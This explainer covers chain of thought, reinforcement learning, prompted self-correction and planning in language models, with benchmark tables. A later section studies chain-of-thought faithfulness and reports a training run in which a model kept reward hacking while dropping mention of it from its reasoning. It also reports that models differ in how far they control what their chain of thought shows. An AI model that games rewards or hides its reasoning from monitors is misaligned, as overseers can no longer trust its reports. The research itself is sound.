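# Chain of thought, self-correction and planning in AI agents

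## What are chain of thought, self-correction and planning in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that continues text, so when given a question, it writes an answer. Chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its final answer. Self-correction means replacing one's own wrong step or answer with a right one. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Planning matters most for agents, which are models that act, receive the result and act again until a task is done. A common account of why agents work is that models that reason in writing learn to catch their own mistakes, that comments from users help them do this, and that a model that catches its mistakes can plan.

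### Text without an eraser

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, in light of all the text so far. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product,

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

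where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. Nothing in this procedure runs backwards. Once a model has drawn a token it cannot revise it, as Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, point out.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses a puzzle to illustrate the trouble with answering before reasoning. A pen and a pencil together cost 2.50 dollars, and the pen costs 2 dollars less than the pencil. The prompt asks for the price of the pen first and the reasoning afterwards. The pen costs 25 cents, but 50 cents is a tempting wrong answer (the pencil would then cost 2 dollars, only 1.50 more). A model that starts with "50 cents" can't go back and change it, and the wrong figure becomes part of the input from which the model predicts the rest of its response.

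A language model can't delete what it has already written, so it has to correct a mistake later in the same text. For example, it might write that the answer is 50 cents, work through the sum, and then write that the answer is 25 cents. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the inability to roll back an early error as the main structural weakness of left-to-right generation. This overstates the problem, because the model can still withdraw an earlier answer in a later sentence, even though the earlier tokens remain. It takes experiments to find out how often models correct themselves when they need to and avoid doing so when they don't.

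Most language models write strictly left to right, but a few can revise what they have already written. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that diffusion models for text fill in many blank positions at once and can blank out doubtful ones again on a later pass. Gat and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to choose recent tokens again based on the ones that followed, and got relative gains of 5 to 10% on common benchmarks. *Reviser* (2026) describes an experimental model with cursor and delete actions, though its deletions mostly remove improbable tokens and make only small, local corrections.

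### The first chain-of-thought prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, January 2022) showed that changing only the prompt could make models much better at word problems. The prompt contained a solved example followed by a new question. In the example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. In the new question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The paper compared two versions of this prompt, which differed only in how the solved example was worded.

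| Prompt | Solved example (tennis balls) | Model's reply (apples) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The answer is 11 | 27 |
| Chain of thought | 5 to start with; 2 cans of 3 make 6; 5 + 6 = 11 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9 |

The second reply is right. The model had the same parameters in both cases and continued in the manner of the example. With eight such examples, PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues were a forerunner of the idea. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes them as intermediate computations, used mainly on programs.

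Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why the steps improved accuracy. They prompted the model to write a row of dots as long as the required equation, so that it used extra tokens without reasoning in them. Accuracy was about the same as without steps. It was also about the same when the model wrote the steps after the answer, which makes sense because the model cannot go back and change the answer. They then read 50 chains that had ended in a wrong answer. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, with a small error such as a miscalculation or one missing step. A second look would have the best chance of catching these errors. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence.

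In these experiments, chain of thought helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. That threshold no longer holds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated through November 2026, lists much smaller models that developers have trained to reason at length, including Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion parameters.

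Four months after the Google paper, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed the whole text back with a short phrase asking for the final answer. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy was still higher with eight worked examples (93.0% and 48.7%), and the added sentence brought no gain on commonsense questions. But the sentence doesn't explain how to solve anything, so the model must already have been able to produce useful steps.

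Developers train reasoning models, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before every answer, so these models no longer need a prompt asking for one. *Towards Reasoning Era*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Qin and colleagues, distinguishes these long chains from the short ones of 2022, which go straight from the question to the answer. A long chain can branch into alternatives and return to an earlier step to check it.

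### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. It reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability at each temperature. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training makes the actions that earned reward more likely, and the thermostat ends up turning the heater on when the room is cold.

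With a language model, the policy is the model, and the prompt is the state it responds to. In the usual set-up, the action is the entire output, including the chain of thought and the answer, and the reward comes once, at the end. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known solution. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

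Suppose the trainer samples four outputs for the apple problem. Two end in 9 and earn 1; two end in 27 and earn 0. One standard method compares each output's reward with the average of the other three. A right output scores 1 − 1/3, or +2/3, and a wrong one scores 0 − 2/3, or −2/3. This difference is the advantage, $A$. Training then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

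where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $a_t$ is the token drawn at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the text before it. In words: make the tokens of the right outputs more probable and the tokens of the wrong ones less so.

In this simple method, every token of an output gets the same advantage. Suppose one of the two right outputs gives 9 directly, while the other contains 27, then a statement that 27 is wrong, and then 9. Both get an advantage of +2/3, so training reinforces the mistake in the second output as well as the correction. Rewarding right answers therefore reinforces whatever tends to produce them, which might be more self-correction or fewer initial mistakes.

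If all four samples are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves, say, 20 to 80% of the time. This is part of the background to the dispute over whether the kind of reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, creates reflection or amplifies reflection that was already there.

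Chasing reward can also wreck a model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, among other tasks. Without a constraint, such training leads to incoherent text that happens to score well. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

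Here $r$ is the original reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\rho$ is the reference model (the model before this training), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an output ten times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty lowers the output's reward by 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text for which the learned reward is still reasonably accurate.

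Many recipes for reasoning models now leave out the penalty. Lambert says this is because checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, and because longer training runs benefit when the model can explore further from where it began.

### Looking again, and getting it right

The model that answered 27 apples might next write "Let me check that," recalculate, and get 27 again. This is reflection, meaning text in which a model re-examines an earlier step or answer, whether or not anything changes. If the model instead finds its mistake and changes its answer to 9 without anyone telling it that something was wrong, that is intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for attempts that rely only on the model's inherent capabilities. If the model changes its answer because a calculator returned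 9 or a user objected, it has corrected itself with external feedback, which can come from people, other models or tools.

People often confuse reflection with correction, and the literature encourages this. Chen, Qin and colleagues write that reflection "ensures that errors are identified and corrected promptly," but their formal definition supports only the claim that a long chain of thought can return to an earlier step. Returning gives the model an opportunity to fix an error or to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

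The term "self-correction" also has more than one meaning. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use it for any procedure in which a model refines a response at the time of answering, possibly with outside tools. Typically, the model gives a first answer, receives feedback on it, and then produces a refined answer. Under this definition, self-correction can make an answer worse. In a narrower sense, the term means replacing a wrong answer with a right one, which is the sense that matters for judging whether the procedure works.

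Experiments on self-correction can include outside information that is easy to miss. In some early studies, the researchers used the known correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model. Kamoi and colleagues add a subtler case, in which the model has a search engine for the revision but not for the first attempt, so any improvement might be due to the search engine.

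Huang and colleagues question intrinsic self-correction by asking why a model that can produce the right answer on a second look didn't produce it on the first. The usual reply is that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding one. This is clearly true of sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes a minute and filling it in may take an hour. It is much less obvious for questions of fact, because a model that misremembers a date may have nothing better to check it against.

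A user's comment counts as external feedback, but comments vary widely in how much information they contain. "Are you sure?" provides almost no information about the answer. "That's wrong" indicates that the answer is incorrect, if the user is right. "The 20 apples are gone, so subtract them" identifies the mistake and provides most of the correction. All three can prompt user-guided reflection, but a success after the third is little evidence that the model could have found the mistake alone.

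### Plans and agents

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. For example, someone with 400 euros and no bookings may want a weekend in Vienna for less than that. Their plan could be to buy a train ticket for Friday evening, reserve a room for two nights and buy a return ticket for Sunday. Each action has to be possible in the state that the earlier ones leave behind, and the last one has to leave the goal satisfied. A list with 350 euros of train tickets followed by a 120-euro room isn't a valid plan, even though it reads well, because only 50 euros are left for the room.

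The first chain-of-thought paper already included a plan. In one of the prompts that Wei and colleagues wrote, a user asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit. The chain of thought leads to the choice of an energy bar, and a list of actions follows: find the bar, pick it up, find the user, and put it down.

An agent doesn't have to settle the whole list in advance. It might look up trains, learn that Friday evening is sold out, and choose Saturday morning instead, which means one night in the hotel and a different budget. Revising a plan resembles correcting an answer, with external feedback at every step. But an action can be harder to undo than a written answer such as 27, which a model can replace with 9 on the next line. An agent that buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday can't get the money back.

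Surveys of reasoning models also use "planning" in a weaker sense. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean a step in the chain of thought that sets the strategy for later steps, such as a decision to find the total before dividing. Such a step may well help on a mathematics problem, but it isn't evidence that the model can keep track of trains, nights and money when planning a trip.

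### The claim, link by link

Chen, Zhou and colleagues credit training on chains of thought, by imitation and by reinforcement, with cultivating both "detailed planning" and "timely reflection." Add users' comments and agents, and the full claim has four links:

1. Writing out intermediate steps improves a model's reasoning.
2. Training, reinforcement learning above all, makes models correct their own mistakes.
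3. Feedback from users improves those corrections.
4. The result is planning good enough for agents to rely on.

Each link can hold or fail separately. The chains of thought from 2022 raised accuracy while going straight to the answer, so the first link can hold without the second. Reinforcement learning might raise scores only by improving first attempts, so a higher score after training is weak evidence of self-correction. A user's comment can help a model that is very poor at finding its own errors, because the user has found the error for it, but a mistaken comment can lead a model to abandon a right answer. The last link can fail too, since an agent with little capacity for intrinsic self-correction might still plan adequately if its tools return clear error messages, and a model that catches every error in its arithmetic might still plan badly, for example by booking a hotel for the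 wrong night.

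## Why does writing out steps help, and where does it stop helping?

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for every earlier token, so a transformer does many computations in parallel. But the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence before producing the next token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or a page of sums.

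Writing out steps gets around the limit. The model takes each new token as input and runs through all 80 layers again. If the token is an intermediate result, such as the 3 in "23 − 20 = 3", the model doesn't have to work it out a second time. So written steps add serial computation, in which each operation needs the result of the one before, and they store results where later steps can read them. This fits the finding of Wei and colleagues that a row of dots was no substitute for reasoning. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it gives later steps no result to use.

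### Five cups in a row

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A prompt lists four swaps between neighboring cups, and the model has to give the final order.

| Places swapped | Row afterwards | Row afterwards, with one slip |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E | B C **D A** E |
| 3 and 4 | B C D A E | B C A D E |
| 1 and 2 | C B D A E | C B A D E |

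A model that writes the row after every swap only has to read the latest row and exchange two neighbors each time. A model that has to give the final row at once must work through all the swaps inside its layers, which may be manageable for four swaps but not for four hundred.

The right-hand column shows how one mistake can make the written method fail. The model puts A and D in the wrong order at the second swap, so the final row is wrong even though the model carries out the other three swaps correctly.

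### What transformers can compute with and without steps

Complexity theorists study this by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains that a transformer that answers without writing out steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A circuit for such a problem keeps the same depth however long the input gets, and its number of gates grows only polynomially. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking permutations (reorderings) of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. A widely held conjecture is that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰. If it is true, then for any given number of layers, some list of swaps is too long for a transformer to follow without writing out steps.

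Five is the smallest number for which this holds. Permutations of four or fewer items form a "solvable" group, and transformers of constant depth can track those without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, one or two layers are enough to track permutations of any number of items, according to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025).

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes *T* steps can simulate any circuit with *T* gates. They also trained transformers to combine permutations of five items, using partial results as the chain of thought, like the rows in the table above. Without the chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing at random from 1 to 5.

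The number of steps matters too. The next table combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and an overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more: nothing outside L, a class relatively close to TC⁰ |
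| About *n* | Any task of tracking a fixed, finite set of states, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs typically have the transformer simulate a simple computer one operation at a time, using the written tokens as memory. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares swaps to everyday phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann," in which each relation moves the reference from one person to another.

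These theorems concern the hardest inputs, and typical inputs can be much easier. Under a complexity assumption, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that on random lists of permutations of five items, a shallow circuit can do little better than determine whether the final order is an even or an odd permutation, which leaves it guessing among 60 of the 120 possible orders. But for a closely related task, a shallow circuit can be right nearly every time if almost every list has only a few entries that change the order. So whether a model needs chain of thought depends on the questions people ask as well as on the type of task.

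The theorems also show only that some setting of the parameters would work. Training might not find that setting, and Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether it would. The 2025 paper on length generalization proves that transformers can learn chains of thought that work on longer problems than those in training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can teach a transformer to reason in steps, but only with suitable training data.

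### Which tasks gain

On this account, writing out steps should help most when each step depends on the result of the last, and little when the difficulty is a missing fact. Kojima and colleagues' 2022 results fit this pattern, with large gains on arithmetic and none on commonsense questions.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) predicts that chains of thought will keep helping on grade-school word problems, which need few steps, but will fail on long tasks in which a single slip ruins the result. It makes no prediction for summaries, dialogue or fiction, where many outputs are acceptable. The paper also discusses *When More Is Less* (2026), which found that accuracy rises with chain length up to a point and then falls, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

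Asking for steps matters less than it did in 2022, because reasoning models write them unprompted. Guo and colleagues started with a prompt that asked every model to show its steps, then added a note encouraging "longer, more careful reasoning." Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points in the four reasoning models and by 0.6 to 1.2 points in the other eight. Since both prompts asked for steps, the test only measures the value of asking for more of them.

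### Where unaided tracking breaks down

The main test in the study by Guo and colleagues is a harder version of the cups problem. The model gets a starting order and a target order of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to find a sequence of neighbor swaps that leads from one to the other. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A program applies the model's swaps and gives credit only if the result matches the target exactly. The study used 5,000 puzzles, with depths from 1 to 60, and twelve models released by November 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

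On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42% with an ordinary chain of thought and 76 to 94% with a solver program. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy by depth.

| Swaps needed | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, told the number of swaps | Solver program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 51.4% | 92.1% |
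| 31–40 | 25.8% | 30.4% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 16.3% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 8.0% | 82.3% |

The "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which accuracy without tools falls below half. It ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to 31 for o3-mini, a reasoning model. Guo and colleagues also gave four of the models tasks drawn from software repair, web navigation and database queries. On these tasks, accuracy was 21 to 44% without tools and 84 to 95% with them, and the horizons were between 19 and 30.

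Some decline is inevitable even if a model is equally careful at every step. With a constant 3% chance of a slip, a chain of 12 steps goes wrong 31% of the time. Guo and colleagues propose that the chance of a slip also grows along the chain:

$$\epsilon(d)=\epsilon_0+\gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, $d$ is the position in the chain, and $\gamma/L_{\text{eff}}$ is the increase per step. (The data determine only this ratio, not $\gamma$ and $L_{\text{eff}}$ separately.) The chance of getting through $m$ steps without an error is then at most

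$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0-\frac{\gamma\,m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right).$$

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are 0.02 for $\epsilon_0$ and 0.001 for the ratio, so the error rate rises from 2% at the start to 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. The bound is about 35% at 30 steps, where the measured accuracy was 34%. The bound falls to 50% at about 22 steps, whereas with a constant error rate of 2% it would take about 35. For 95% reliability, the formula allows only two or three steps.

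A growing error rate fits the data clearly better than a constant one. But the growth is inferred from how accuracy falls with depth, since Guo and colleagues didn't measure the error rate at each position. Deeper puzzles also had more items, which could make each swap harder to track. Two other tasks in the study varied length while holding size fixed and gave horizons in the same range, so puzzle size probably isn't the whole explanation.

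The gap between results with and without the solver is an upper limit on what tools can add, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because the solver finds the entire solution and the model only has to call it and copy out the result. The study also never tested the models without written steps, so it shows where chains of thought fail but not how much they help before that point.

### Is the ceiling architectural?

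Guo and colleagues attribute the horizon to the transformer architecture. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. They argue that attention spreads more thinly as the chain grows, so the model picks out the current state less reliably. They also argue that training can't remove this limit.

Neither encouraging longer reasoning nor training on solutions of exactly the right length helped much. After Llama-3.1-8B had trained on 5,000 perfect solutions, its accuracy beyond 20 swaps went from 18.4% to 19.3%. Both methods should have helped a lot if the problem were merely that models prefer chains of the wrong length.

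This is decent evidence against the preference account, though Guo and colleagues chose the thresholds for "a lot" themselves. It is much weaker evidence for a ceiling, because the models may have had too little practice at long, exact tracking. Results from one model with 8 billion parameters and 5,000 examples can't rule that out, and Guo and colleagues call for larger models and datasets.

Some of their other results suggest that training does matter. The model with the longest horizon is o3-mini, ahead of the larger o3 (29) and Claude Opus 4.5 (27). Guo and colleagues attribute this to reasoning strategies that extend the horizon "beyond what architecture alone predicts." If training can teach such strategies, architecture alone doesn't determine the horizon. A cleaner test would compare two models with the same architecture, only one of which was extensively trained in reasoning.

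The evidence for the mechanism is also thin. In five open models, attention spread out as chains grew, and accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations of −0.68 to −0.74. But both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if spreading didn't cause errors. By the paper's calculation, the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the model requires, and the source of the rest is unmeasured. The horizon grows with network width across four open models, but a formula based on parameter count fits those four points at least as well.

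The expressivity theorems are also evidence against a strict ceiling, since even one or two layers can track permutations indefinitely if each step is exact. The theorems don't guarantee that a trained model will be exact, but newer models have written valid plans of several hundred steps, which is hard to reconcile with a limit near 31 for transformers in general. A thesis with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), describes the horizon as a "wall" and fits a formula to twelve architectures. The conference paper more cautiously fits only the four models whose architectures are public and comparable. The figures of 19 to 31 are best read as measurements of models from 2024 and 2025 on this kind of task. The advice to hand exact, repetitive work to a program doesn't depend on why the models fail.

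### Do the written steps show what produced the answer?

When a task needs more serial steps than the layers can supply, an ordinary transformer has to do part of the computation in its chain of thought. Even then, the intermediate results don't have to be readable words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers models that run through their layers repeatedly before writing anything, which lets them do serial computation without text. When a model can answer a question within its layers, the chain of thought may be an argument for an answer it has already reached.

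Researchers test this by planting a hint and checking whether the model's use of it appears in the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad set of academic subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. The five hints written as text produced 10,276 switches. The sixth, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely caused one.

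Young then used two methods to measure how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any chain with telltale phrases as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, per Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, per phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
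| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rate, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. So a chain of thought often reveals an influence, but not reliably.

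The exact percentages are less reliable. The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint, presumably because a chain can mention the professor and then present the answer as independent reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young writes that the ranking of the models is stable across the methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, against 39% in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference.

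Some switches may also have happened by chance, because each model answered the question without a hint only once, and models don't always give the same answer twice. Chance switches would count as unacknowledged influence. They would matter most for the hint about an earlier answer, which changed only about 11% of answers, and might partly explain why its acknowledgment rate is so low.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the influenced chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

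Training can make chains of thought less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means earning a high training score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and "not part of any production model." During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

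If the run began with 100 hacks in some batch of tasks, and the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then about 11 would have been silent at the start and about 46 of 126 at the end. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, the penalty did far more to change the model's vocabulary than to stop it from hacking.

This is what we would expect from the reward rule. Penalizing chains of thought that mention a shortcut makes them less likely, but it doesn't penalize outputs that take the shortcut without mentioning it. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

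Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in a chain of thought when prompted to. In October 2026, Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any other current model, and that even weaker Gemini models had more than OpenAI's models. The more control a model has, the weaker the evidence that it took no shortcut when its chain of thought doesn't mention one.

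## Can a model correct its answer just by being asked to check it?

In prompted self-correction, a model usually answers a question, critiques its own answer, and then revises the answer based on that critique. The model gets no external feedback. Some versions combine the critique and revision in one prompt.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) repeated the critique and rewriting steps in a loop. The prompt for each rewrite contains all the earlier drafts and critiques. The loop ends when the critique indicates that nothing needs fixing, or after four rounds. In one example, the first draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. The critique is that this is slow and that the program could use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which the next draft does.

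The method worked well on tasks where drafts can be better or worse in many ways. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Accuracy on grade-school math problems barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's critiques of its math answers amounted to "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed revisions of programs and math answers. In 61% of them the model had suggested a bad fix in its critique, in 33% it had located the error in the wrong place, and in only 6% it had carried out a good suggestion incorrectly.

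### With and without the right answers

The early studies that relied on known answers reported large gains on reasoning problems. In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated those studies' procedure, first with the known answers and then without them, so the model had to determine whether to keep its answer. Both versions allowed up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and question set | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised, without known answers |
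|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even the largest gain in the table takes little skill, because CommonsenseQA questions have only five options. Replacing each rejected answer with a random untried option would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9%.

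Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to an incomplete first prompt. The task was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, whereas the critique listed the missing ones. When they asked for all the concepts at the start, the first drafts covered 81.8% of them, compared with the 67.0% Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising the new drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

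Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that leading prompts caused much of the damage. For example, when asked where to find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose a field. Told to find problems with this answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". It kept its original answer when the prompt neutrally asked whether that answer was the most appropriate one. With neutral prompts and a temperature of zero (which makes the model always pick the most probable token), revision raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 75.92% to 76.49%, a gain of seven questions out of 1,221. A better prompt can therefore prevent the collapse to 42%, but so small a gain is very weak evidence of an ability to self-correct.

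### Fixed minus broken

Suppose a fraction $a$ of the first answers are right. Revision fixes a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction $b$ of the right ones. The right answers at the end are the ones that were right and survived, $a(1-b)$, plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed, $(1-a)f$. The second accuracy is therefore

$$a' = a(1-b)+(1-a)f = a+(1-a)f-ab.$$

In words, it is the first accuracy, plus the share of all answers that revision fixes, minus the share that it breaks. Revision pays only if the second term is larger than the third, which means

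$$b<\frac{f(1-a)}{a}.$$

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly at first, and revision fixes 30% of the 100 wrong answers, it gains 30 correct answers. Revision then improves overall accuracy only if it changes fewer than 30 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, or about 3.3%. This limit gets stricter as the model's first accuracy rises. With the same 30% fix rate, the limit is 30% at a first accuracy of 50%, but only 0.3% at 99%.

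Published rates can mislead because $f$ is a share of wrong answers and $b$ is a share of right ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that corrects 10.8% of wrong answers and breaks 3.9% of right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 73%. On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models without long chains of thought fixed 233 answers and broke 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, presumably because the models had more right answers to break on the easy ones.

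Strong models may also fix a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, both less accurate, fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. The DeepSeek model isn't necessarily worse at checking, since the few problems it got wrong were probably the hardest. But at those rates, checking would lower its accuracy if it changed more than about 1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

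### Where checking helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks. They chose the tasks because a second look seemed likely to help, so their results are weak evidence of how often revision helps in general.

The clearest case is SAT, short for satisfiability. The model gets a logical formula made of clauses such as "x1 or x15 or not x19" and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. As with sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find. The study used 234 solvable formulas. The next table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. "Fixed" and "broken" are percentages of all questions, so adding "fixed" to the first accuracy and subtracting "broken" gives the accuracy after checking.

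| Task and model | First answer | Fixed | Broken | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| SAT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 82.9 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| BBEH, Mistral Large | 27.75 | 8.5 | 9.75 | 26.5 |
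| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.5 |
| BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 | 7.0 | 3.25 | 42.75 |
| BBEH, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.75 | 47.75 |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |

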